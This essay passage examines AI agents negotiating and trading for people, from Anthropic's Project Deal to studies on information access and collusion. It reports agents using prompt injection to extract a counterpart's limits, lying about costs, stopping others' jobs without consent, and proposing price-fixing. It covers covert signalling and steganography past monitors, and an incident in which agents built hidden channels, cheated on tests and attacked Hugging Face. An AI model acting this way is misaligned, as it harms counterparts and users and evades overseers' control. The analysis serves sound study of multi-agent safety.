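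A $5 overrun is too small to justify a lawsuit. A cheaper remedy is a channel rule that an acceptance takes effect only after the buyer's payment service approves the exact amount. The service can refuse $105 without revealing the buyer's limit to the seller. Without this rule, the service might block the payment while the contract remained valid, and the buyer would owe $105 for a bicycle that the agent could not pay for.

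## How agents have bargained in trials

None of these safeguards helps a principal whose agent bargains badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is one of the most realistic tests of how well agents bargain. During one week in December 2025, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's San Francisco employees.

Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend, which the company later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents posted listings and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where software chose at random which agent went next. They closed deals without checking with anyone.

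The agents had no bargaining protocol and no separate message type for offers. They still made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Small sales among colleagues evidently don't need a protocol. But colleagues have little reason to cheat someone they will meet in person to exchange the item. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

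### What a stronger model is worth

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and kept secret which run would count. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, and they got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

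Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. This $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two groups of sales involved different items. When Anthropic compares comparable sales, it attributes $2.45 to the buyer's model.

Opus users' better prices came at the expense of the people they traded with. They may also have won some of their extra deals by reaching buyers and sellers before Haiku users did. The evidence is weak, but the run that counted, with Opus on every side, had 186 deals, while the four runs averaged about 196. A higher total would have suggested that stronger agents were finding sales that weaker ones would have missed, which could have been a gain for everyone.

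Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus, so it would be safer to conclude that people didn't notice much of a disadvantage.

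A common channel would do little about this gap by itself. When Opus offered a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. A structured offer would still have carried Haiku's $40 asking price. A channel could help more by publishing recent prices for similar goods, so that a weak agent could choose a sensible opening price. It could also use procedures that depend less on bargaining skill, such as an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

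Michelle Vaccaro, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, thinks strong agents could either narrow or widen the differences between people, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. She says capable models could bargain expertly for people who have no time to learn how and can't afford to hire someone. But if the people with the most resources use the strongest agents, existing advantages could grow.

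### What agents don't know about their principals

In Project Swap, the sequel from September 2026, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee talked with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and an agent then traded on their behalf. The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents represented them.

The typical agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while tossing a coin would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well given what they knew, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about their people's preferences.

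Project Deal produced a memorable case of the same problem. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

No message format can convey a preference that neither agent has been given. A longer interview with the principal would help, as would letting the agent check with the principal before agreeing to a deal. A2A already lets an agent pause a task to get authorization, and requiring that pause before expensive purchases would probably have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. The rule would be less useful for cheap books, because people would soon tire of approving each trade.

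### Whether toughness pays

Anthropic reran every Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Still, agents told to be hard-nosed did slightly better, as 凤凰网 reports. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their principal's list so that everyone would get one. A principal who wanted the best available book might reasonably object to this.

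In Project Deal, asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to the price. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which instructions mattered more. The researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents and offered prizes for the best. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent faced every other in three separate negotiations, over the price of a chair, a lease, and a job offer, the last two with several terms each. The study covers about 120,000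 negotiations, and Vaccaro's count has since passed 180,000.

A second model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. Warm agents reached deals more often. In completed deals, warm agents got less than cold agents, while dominant agents got more for themselves but created less value for the two sides combined. In the lease and job negotiations, the warm agents' extra deals more than made up for their weaker terms.

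A principal who compares agents only on completed deals can pick the wrong one. In a hypothetical example, a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations for an average of 50 points, and a dominant agent closes 75% for an average of 56. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the dominant one 42.

Competitors wrote their own prompts, so a warm prompt may also have been a more careful one, and the study can't fully separate the two. Its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about models, because Vaccaro and colleagues used one model and let hundreds of competitors vary the instructions freely, while Anthropic varied the model and its Project Deal participants mostly gave a few remarks in an interview. Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends on how much each differs between the two sides. Both could differ a great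 deal on an open channel.

### Agents that manipulate their counterparts

The agent that claimed the most value for itself in the competition manipulated its counterpart with prompt injection, which means sending a message containing text that the receiving model treats as a command. The counterpart then revealed its private bargaining position, and the agent resisted any terms worse than those it had learned.

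Counterparts disliked this, and the agent ranked in the bottom 4% for their satisfaction. It didn't win the overall prize because the scoring counted satisfaction as well as gains. The best all-round agent reasoned through its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and took precautions against leaking this plan. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

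In real markets, no judge deducts points for leaving a counterpart unhappy. The person who wrote the manipulative instructions worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already influence commercial systems. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and may be harder to fool, but attackers have better models too.

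A channel could block the attack by allowing only numbers and fixed labels, which leave no room for a command. But it would also block sentences like "I could deliver it for $5", and so prevent some of the best deals. A compromise would be to permit free text but keep each principal's limit in a separate program that the language model can't read and that only approves or refuses a price. Identity and ratings would also help. The manipulator's counterparts in the competition gave it bad scores, but the next victim would never see them in a market where each sale goes through a different private chat.

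### Taking the first offer

Before haggling, a buyer's agent must find sellers and compare their proposals. In its *Magentic Marketplace* announcement, Microsoft said it hopes agents will do this well enough to reduce platform lock-in and the advantage of the better-informed side. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market with invented customers and businesses, where agents on both sides searched, asked questions, sometimes negotiated, and paid.

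The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search had already found the right businesses. They did much worse with more options, and one reviewer quoted by InfoQ (2025) called the models "overwhelmed and indecisive". All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received. Replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer, so a seller would do well to spend money on faster replies.

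A standard could help here without any change to the models. A channel could hold all proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together in random order. The contract net protocol already gave bidders a deadline in 1980. Sellers would gain nothing by answering faster. An agent that picks the first item on a list would still choose badly, but no seller could systematically profit from that habit.

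It is unclear whether the newest models still accept the first offer, and general progress may not be enough to fix such habits. Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar*, a vendor's summary of a 2026 paper on simulated markets, reports that general reasoning ability did not predict the market failures studied in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4. Newer models also have the related fault of completing a purchase before reading other agents' messages.

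### One agent each, or one for everybody

That fault appears in a study of agents that share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which each user had their own agent with a "coordinator", a single agent that served all users. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a budget for running AI models, programmers competing to get fixes into a software release, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint food order or booking.

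The coordinator did better in all four settings. For the first three, the table shows the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the team's agents could message each other.

| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | Value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
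| Software release | Value of included fixes, as % of the best possible | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic | % of urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 |

In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

The failures in the group orders are the easiest for a channel to fix. The user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout while any message was unread. Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of these reruns, up from 45.5% without the rule, and Sonnet 5 in 62.3%, up from 30.3%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference.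 A bargaining protocol could similarly block an agent from accepting an offer while it has unread messages from the other side. This would stop a buyer's agent from accepting $90 before reading a message from the seller's agent saying that the frame was cracked.

Teams sharing a budget struggled because nobody took charge. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In the software release, Opus 5 did about as well without a lead as with one if every agent knew the order of priority. A channel can easily distribute such an order, but somebody has to set it, and principals from different companies would each want to come first.

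GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. A shared service could require the owner's consent before an agent stops or shrinks a job, but this rule might lower total output, because episodes with interference usually scored higher than those without.

Agents can avoid another kind of crowding with hardly any communication. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model had to spread themselves over limited resources, and copies with identical information tended to make the same choice. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 out of eight for OpenAI's Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12 and raised Gemini's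 only to 5.50. A channel could easily assign different numbers, but whether they help depends on the model, since Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever number it saw.

The clinic trial is a reason not to expect too much of a channel. Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for those that could. The clinic's patient notes already let agents share information, so messages added little and gave them more to read. Most of the failures came from the agents' habits. Opus 5 tended to book urgent patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 offered them the waiting list or self-care advice. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate, when agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, use what they heard from other callers, and book before ending the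 call.

A channel also can't make agents truthful, since it would deliver a typed message about an invented allergy as reliably as one about a real allergy. In more than half of the Claude teams' group orders, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, even for its own teams, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against people's.

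The coordinator is a useful benchmark, but it isn't a practical alternative for a buyer and a seller. The users in these scenarios competed only mildly, and most of their requests left room for compromise. In the bicycle sale, an agent serving both sides would have to learn both reservation prices, and each side would have reason to lie to it.

### Few trials mix developers

Almost none of this evidence comes from agents from different developers bargaining for real people, which is what a common channel is for. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model, and Project Swap was, in Anthropic's words, "a miniature market of Claudes". All of Vaccaro and colleagues' competitors used the same OpenAI model. *Worse Together* tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but each team ran on a single model, as did each pair in the message-checking experiment. The stag hunt with four models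 and the game of conquest mixed models from different developers, but neither involved buying or selling for a real person.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), published on December 5, describes a new, larger comparison in which Yale researchers set five leading models against each other to find out which does best and why. The announcement does not name the models or the winner.

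Results from a single developer's models may not hold when agents come from different developers. Two copies of one model may understand each other's hints unusually well. If so, agents from different companies will misunderstand each other more often and gain more from explicit offers. Copies of one model may also be unusually kind to each other. In Project Deal, one employee let their agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". This is harmless in a $3 sale, but a seller would want to know whether its agent goes easier on buyers' agents from the same developer.

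## Who can read the messages, and what readers can miss

The buyer's agent in the bicycle sale knows that its principal would pay up to $100. The channel's access rules determine who else can learn that figure. The possible readers are the seller's agent, other agents in the market, the two principals, the company that operates the channel, and an auditor or regulator. Each could do something useful with what they read, but most could also use it against the buyer.

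### What the other side does with a limit

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent gains from knowing the other side's limit. Two copies of a model haggled over one item using two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or refuse. In one condition, both agents learned only that some price would suit both of them. In another, both learned the seller's exact minimum price and the buyer's exact maximum.

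With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. In games between GPT-5.1 agents, exact information helped whichever agent made the offer. When the seller opened, it raised the seller's average share of the surplus from 68.8% to 97.3%, which for the bicycle would mean a price of $99.46 instead of $93.76. When the buyer opened, it cut the seller's average share from 27.4% to 0.4%, which would mean a price of $80.08.

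The pattern was similar when only the seller knew both figures. Sellers on all ten models gained when they made the single offer. When the buyer made it, sellers on nine of the ten models gained nothing or lost, because a seller facing a final offer can't use the knowledge that the buyer would have paid more.

So a buyer whose limit is visible will pay close to $100 if the seller can name the last price. On a channel with no limit on rounds, a patient seller can keep refusing, so a careful buyer should assume the seller will hold out for that price. Longer talks reduced the seller's advantage for some models. With six messages and exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers who opened got 74.5% of the surplus, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7%.

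Disclosure also helps by ruling out bluffs that destroy small deals. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.6. The buyer offered 25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer went up to 26, the seller refused again, and they made no deal.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired models from four different developers, which few trials have done. They scored each result by how evenly it split the surplus. For the bicycle, the score of a price *p* would be

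4(*p* − 80)(100 − *p*) / 20²,

which is 1 at $90, 0.19 at $99 and 0 if there is no sale. When the surplus was small, exact information raised the average score of all six pairings, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When it was large, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower.

Agents can also agree without such disclosure. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew about demand. The agents reached a deal, whether good or bad, in 98.9% of them.

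### Competitors, principals and the operator

Suppose three bicycle shops can all see the buyer's $100 limit, and each would sell for $80. Seeing the limit does the buyer little harm if the shops compete, since another shop can undercut a $99 price by asking for $95. But if they don't compete, all three know exactly how much they can charge. Visible offers, by contrast, can help the side that receives them. A buyer who can show a quote of $88 may get one of $86, and a seller benefits when rival buyers can see a bid of $90 and top it.

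Each principal has good reason to read what their own agent said. The owner of two identical snowboards might have caught the mistake in time by reading the messages. But a principal who reads the whole conversation also learns what the other side revealed in confidence, for example that the seller is moving abroad on Saturday and must get rid of the bicycle. One remedy is to let the agents share everything inside a sealed program that shows people only the final terms. The buyer then can't check whether their agent bargained well or revealed the buyer's limit in its first message.

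The operator of the channel could do more with access than anyone else. It could remove messages that contain commands aimed at the receiving model, settle disputes using a neutral copy of the messages, or propose the deal itself. Erdogan and colleagues tested the last role in a game where two agents swapped goods they valued differently. A third copy of the model acted as mediator. It was told to maximize the two agents' total gains, and each agent could privately refuse its proposal. With exact information about both sides, the mediator came close to the best possible result. Without a mediator, agents given the same information did worse than agents who knew only how the other side ranked the goods.

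Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediation in general, because agents that each serve their own principal well can produce an outcome that is bad for everyone. In the experiment, however, the researchers gave the mediator true values, while a real operator would have to rely on what each side told it. With less information, the mediator did worse than direct talks. An operator that earns a commission on the price, or sells bicycles itself, would also have a reason to misuse the buyer's limit. A single break-in could expose every customer's limits.

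Auditors and regulators need access mainly to detect fraud, unauthorized deals and agreements between sellers, and they can usually wait until after the sale. By then nobody can use the buyer's $100 limit to bargain over this bicycle, although it may still help somebody guess what the buyer would pay for the next one. Waiting therefore avoids much of the commercial harm of an audit, but the auditor can't stop a bad deal before it happens.

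### Keeping secrets while keeping a record

Agents may need to protect information other than prices. Suppose a bicycle shop wants to buy a manufacturer's test data on which frames crack. The shop can't judge what the data are worth without seeing them, and once it has seen them, it has no need to pay. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) propose that a buyer's agent inspect the data, judge whether they answer the buyer's question, and then, unlike a human expert, forget them if the buyer doesn't purchase. The seller still has to trust that the agent's software deletes what it read, so the scheme needs a program that neither side can alter.

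Personal data raise a harder problem, because what an agent may reveal depends on who is asking and why. Hylak thinks ordinary access controls won't be enough, since people who face endless permission requests eventually switch them all off, and he expects agents to need something closer to social skills. He also suggests dividing sensitive work between agents. An agent that helps with someone's mental health needs to know a lot about them, but it doesn't need to be able to email a colleague. Dividing the work seems more dependable than relying on social skills, because a shopping agent that has never seen a medical record can't leak it, however a seller's agent phrases its request.

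Several designs fall between full access and none. A service could collect both sides' limits and announce only whether a deal is possible, which is what agents learned in the less informative condition of the haggling experiment. It could also publish final prices a week later, without names. Both designs would give an overseer little to investigate.

With a sealed record, the channel stores every message encrypted, and both agents keep a hash so that nobody can replace the record later. Opening the record takes two keys, one held by the operator and one by an independent custodian, who agrees only for a stated cause, such as a complaint or a court order. So the operator can't browse the records for buyers' limits, and an honest buyer and seller will probably never have theirs opened.

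The weakness is that someone has to suspect wrongdoing first. Two shops that fix prices won't complain about each other, and their customers may not know. Opening a random sample would help against repeated misconduct. If the custodian opened 1% of records at random and the shops had 200 incriminating conversations, the chance of opening at least one would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

For a single incriminating conversation it would be 1%. An operator can also see who talked to whom and when without opening any messages. Hundreds of messages between two rival shops that never sell each other anything would be a good reason to investigate.

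### Public promises and private ones

Access also affects whether agents cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a game like the common-pot game described earlier, again with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6, but without punishment. Because five players shared the pot, an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it gave.

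Six models took part, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each group consisted of copies of one model. Depending on the condition, an agent could send a public message to the whole group, a private message to one other agent, both, or neither. The table gives averages over the six models, with Gemini's results below.

| | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
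|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 59% | 92% | 70% | 92% |
| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation rate | 55.5% | 99.5% | 31.5% | 93% |

Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so the token averages are more informative. By this measure too, public messages helped much more than private ones, and adding private messages to public ones did no harm on average. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms that agents follow, while private ones lead to side deals that nobody can enforce. In other versions of the game, agents agreed privately to trade votes for rewards, but carried out only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

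The Gemini result is weak evidence that private talk can be worse than silence. With no messages, Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time in this batch of games and 96% in a separate batch. Since the same condition produced results about 40 points apart, the 24-point drop with private talk could easily be noise. The average over all six models was steadier, at 59% in this batch and 63% in the separate one.

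The two kinds of message also differed in audience size as well as secrecy. A public message reached four agents and a private one reached only one, so private talk may have failed because too few agents heard each promise. Openness did not make every model honest, since Qwen Plus broke about a third of its public promises.

"Public" here meant visible to the other players, and no outsider was reading. The experiment therefore supports letting everyone who relies on a promise see it, but it isn't evidence that an auditor's presence makes agents cooperate.

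### When everyone knows what everyone would pay

Erdogan and colleagues' auction experiment seems to support secrecy instead. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit of the same good. All six named a price simultaneously and could not revise it. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least the asking price, and matching stopped at the first pair whose bid was lower.

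In one condition, agents knew their own figure and how the others' figures ranked, for example which buyer valued the good most. In the other condition, they knew everyone's exact figure. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain that five of the ten models achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
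| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact figures lowered the gains of all nine models other than Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also lowered the gains of all six pairings of models from different developers, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The software still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay $100 asks for $97, and a buyer who knows that the seller would take $80 bids $83. Each demand would make sense if the other side gave way, but because both sides make theirs at once, they lose a sale that would have produced a $20 surplus. The losses were greatest where the surplus was large, because both sides had more to try to claim.

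Part of this comes from the format. Agents that can haggle can recover from incompatible opening prices, and in the six-message negotiations exact information improved the average score for seven of the ten models. Rankings also disclose information, so the comparison doesn't support total secrecy. In the game of swapping goods, exact values became more useful as the deals grew more complicated, because an agent can't propose the best swap among thousands if it doesn't know what the other side wants. With ten kinds of goods, exact values raised the gains of nine models, and GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

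The results of the auctions and the common-pot game are compatible because the experiments varied different things. In the common-pot game, Seyedin and colleagues varied who heard an agent's promises. The payoff rules were the same for everybody, so agents had no valuations to hide. In the auctions, Erdogan and colleagues varied who knew the valuations, and nobody could make promises. A channel could follow both results by showing "I will ship on Friday" to everyone who depends on the shipment and letting agents say that they care more about delivery than color, while keeping the $80 and the $100 private.

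### A letter the warden has read

Access is useful only if readers understand what they see. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence if any of it is in cipher, so they have to hide the plan inside a letter that looks ordinary. This is called steganography. Unlike encryption, which hides what a message means, it hides the existence of a second message.

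*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (December 2025), a survey, warns of hidden channels running on top of official protocols. It reports that research has found language models capable of covert signaling, but judges that they could not yet do it reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion more generally, as one of three ways groups of agents can fail, alongside conflict and poor coordination.

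A warden can also rewrite the letters. During the Second World War, American postal censors rephrased telegrams in case the exact wording was a signal. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. An operator could likewise have a program reword agents' messages, but this works poorly for commerce because changing the text invalidates a digital signature, and the buyer could reasonably deny having made an offer that the operator phrased.

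### Forms, free text and formats for machines

Fixed fields limit the problem without altering anybody's words. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the room for hidden content in a message is proportional to

*n* × *H*,

where *n* is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *H* measures, in bits, how freely the sender can choose each token. It puts *H* at several bits for typical messages between agents. At two bits per token, a 200-token paragraph would have room for about 400 bits. An offer form with a whole-dollar price from $80 to $100 and a yes-or-no box for delivery allows only 21 × 2 = 42 different messages. That is less than 6 bits, and the genuine offer uses most of them.

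Forms reduce how much hidden content each message can carry, but small amounts can still add up over a long exchange. Forms also limit what agents can offer. An agent can't propose "I'll take $85 if you help me carry it downstairs" unless the form has a field for that kind of condition. A reasonable compromise is to put binding terms in fixed fields and allow a short note beside them, so that an overseer can concentrate on the notes.

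Agents can coordinate without hiding anything in their messages. The same survey describes agents that colluded openly through statements that were each true and harmless on their own. A detector for steganography would find nothing, and neither would a person who read the messages separately. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly argues that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. An overseer therefore has to look at whole conversations and at what the agents do afterwards.

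People couldn't read formats made only for machines, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive them. Two agents might save time and money by exchanging compressed codes, or numbers taken directly from a model's internal calculations. An overseer would need a program to translate these and would have little way to check the translation. Structured fields don't have this drawback, because anyone can read "price: 90 USD". According to the survey, rules for governing agents generally assume that people can understand the messages.

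A log therefore needs to be understandable as well as complete. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists auditability and legibility as separate principles for managing agents. A standard could meet both by requiring a plain-language version of every binding message and giving that version priority in a dispute.

Overseers might also want to see the reasoning behind a message, such as the note in which the Sonnet seller calculated its profit before denying that it had one. Usually only the developer or the firm running the agent can see this reasoning, and it may become less informative. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its Astra model could reveal about potential misbehavior.

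### Agents that made their own channel

Agents can find ways to communicate even without a standard channel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during training in May and June 2026, agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages through a shared system. OpenAI rebuilt the system in early July, and within days agents had restored contact during a test of their hacking skills. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

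METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some offered their expertise in exchange for help, a simple form of trade for which nobody had given them a protocol.

The messages were also not very hard to find. A team at OpenAI noticed some of them in late May, but the people leading the response in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Nolan describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents spent about two months swapping tips for cheating on tests on a little-used German programming wiki. They made more than 15,000 edits to pages that anyone could read, but public access did little good while nobody was paying attention. When moderators began deleting the pages,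 one agent pointed the others to a backup.

Agents can communicate without a standard, but it is less certain that shopping and selling agents would do so, because the conditions in this case were unusual. The agents came from one developer, ran with reduced safeguards and shared internal systems. Many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved, so they had a strong motive to look for help. OpenAI suspects that they had generalized from other training in which it lets agents work together. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent from different companies have less in common, although the wiki suggests that the open web can be enough for agents to communicate.

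Stopping communication is also harder than making it rarer. Without a common format, an agent has to find a counterpart and work out how to reach it, which probably deters much casual contact. A standard removes that effort for honest and dishonest agents alike.

The case is also not evidence that a standard would have prevented the incident. OpenAI says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it already has an approved tool for agents that work on the same task. Agents that wanted to share stolen credentials would have had little reason to use a channel that an overseer was reading. Keeping agents apart requires separating the systems they run on, whatever message formats exist. An overseer who reads only the official channel will miss any agreement that agents reach elsewhere, so evidence from outside the channel, such as the prices that sellers later charge, also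 matters.

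## How agents come to collude on price

Two bicycle shops would both earn more if neither sold for less than $95, but each could earn still more by quietly selling at $94. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high form a cartel, and every cartel's members are tempted to undercut each other in this way. The cartel lasts only if a seller that undercuts the others loses more from later punishment than it gains now.

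### What holds a cartel together

Suppose each shop earns $4,000 a month when they compete and $10,000 when both charge the high price. A shop that undercuts while the other keeps its price up earns $18,000 that month. The other shop then stops cooperating for good, and both go back to $4,000. Call the profits *N* for competing, *C* for colluding and *D* for cheating once, and let *d* be the value today of a dollar next month. Colluding forever is worth *C*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *D* now and *dN*/(1 − *d*) later. Colluding is at least as good when

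*d* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*) = (18 − 10) / (18 − 4) ≈ 0.57.

The same formula gave the 35% threshold in the repeated game between people and GPT-5.2. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for two sellers, who must both be patient enough, and shows that the threshold rises with the price the sellers want to keep, because a higher price makes undercutting more tempting.

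Impatience alone is unlikely to stop many firms from colluding. A shop that can earn 10% a year on its money values next month's dollar at about 99 cents, far above the 57 cents needed to sustain collusion. Software makes cheating even less attractive, since a rival's agent can respond to a price cut within minutes.

Secret discounts are a bigger problem for a cartel. If the other shop notices a price cut only with probability *r*, the condition that Keppo and colleagues derive becomes

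*d* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / [(*D* − *C*) + *r*(*C* − *N*)].

For the bicycle shops, the threshold rises to 0.73 if *r* is one half and to 0.93 if *r* is one tenth. A public log of offers would help customers compare prices, but it would also raise *r*, because each shop could check whether the other was keeping to the agreement.

More sellers also make cheating more tempting. Suppose *n* identical shops share a fixed profit equally, a shop that cheats takes all of it for a month, and the competition that follows leaves no profit. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two shops and 0.9 for ten.

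### What messages add

The condition shows whether a cartel could last at a given price, but many prices may satisfy it. Without messages, a shop that wants to move from $90 to $95 has to raise its price alone and lose customers until the other follows. With messages, the shops can agree on the new price in one sentence. Messages also make it easier to share out customers, for instance by giving each shop one side of town, and they can prevent an accidental price war. A shop clearing out last year's frames at $85 can explain this before the other shop retaliates.

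Messages do not give anyone a reason to keep the agreement. "We will stay at $95" is cheap talk, because a shop that plans to charge $94 also has a reason to send it. People sometimes keep such promises anyway. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment in which human subjects who could talk kept colluding where theory predicts they would not. It contrasts them with language-model agents, which have reached high prices without a communication channel.

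A channel that makes promises binding could give the shops a reason to keep to an agreed price. Suppose each shop deposits more than $8,000, and a program pays a shop's deposit to the other shop if it sells below $95. Breaking the agreement even once would then be unprofitable. Courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements, but the program could transfer the deposit without one. Deposits and automatic payments that protect buyers from dishonest sellers could therefore also stop members of a cartel from undercutting each other.

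Agents that can contact competitors privately sometimes propose fixing prices. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti et al., 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machines in a simulation. The agents used 13 models and had instructions to make a profit, but none about honesty or collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

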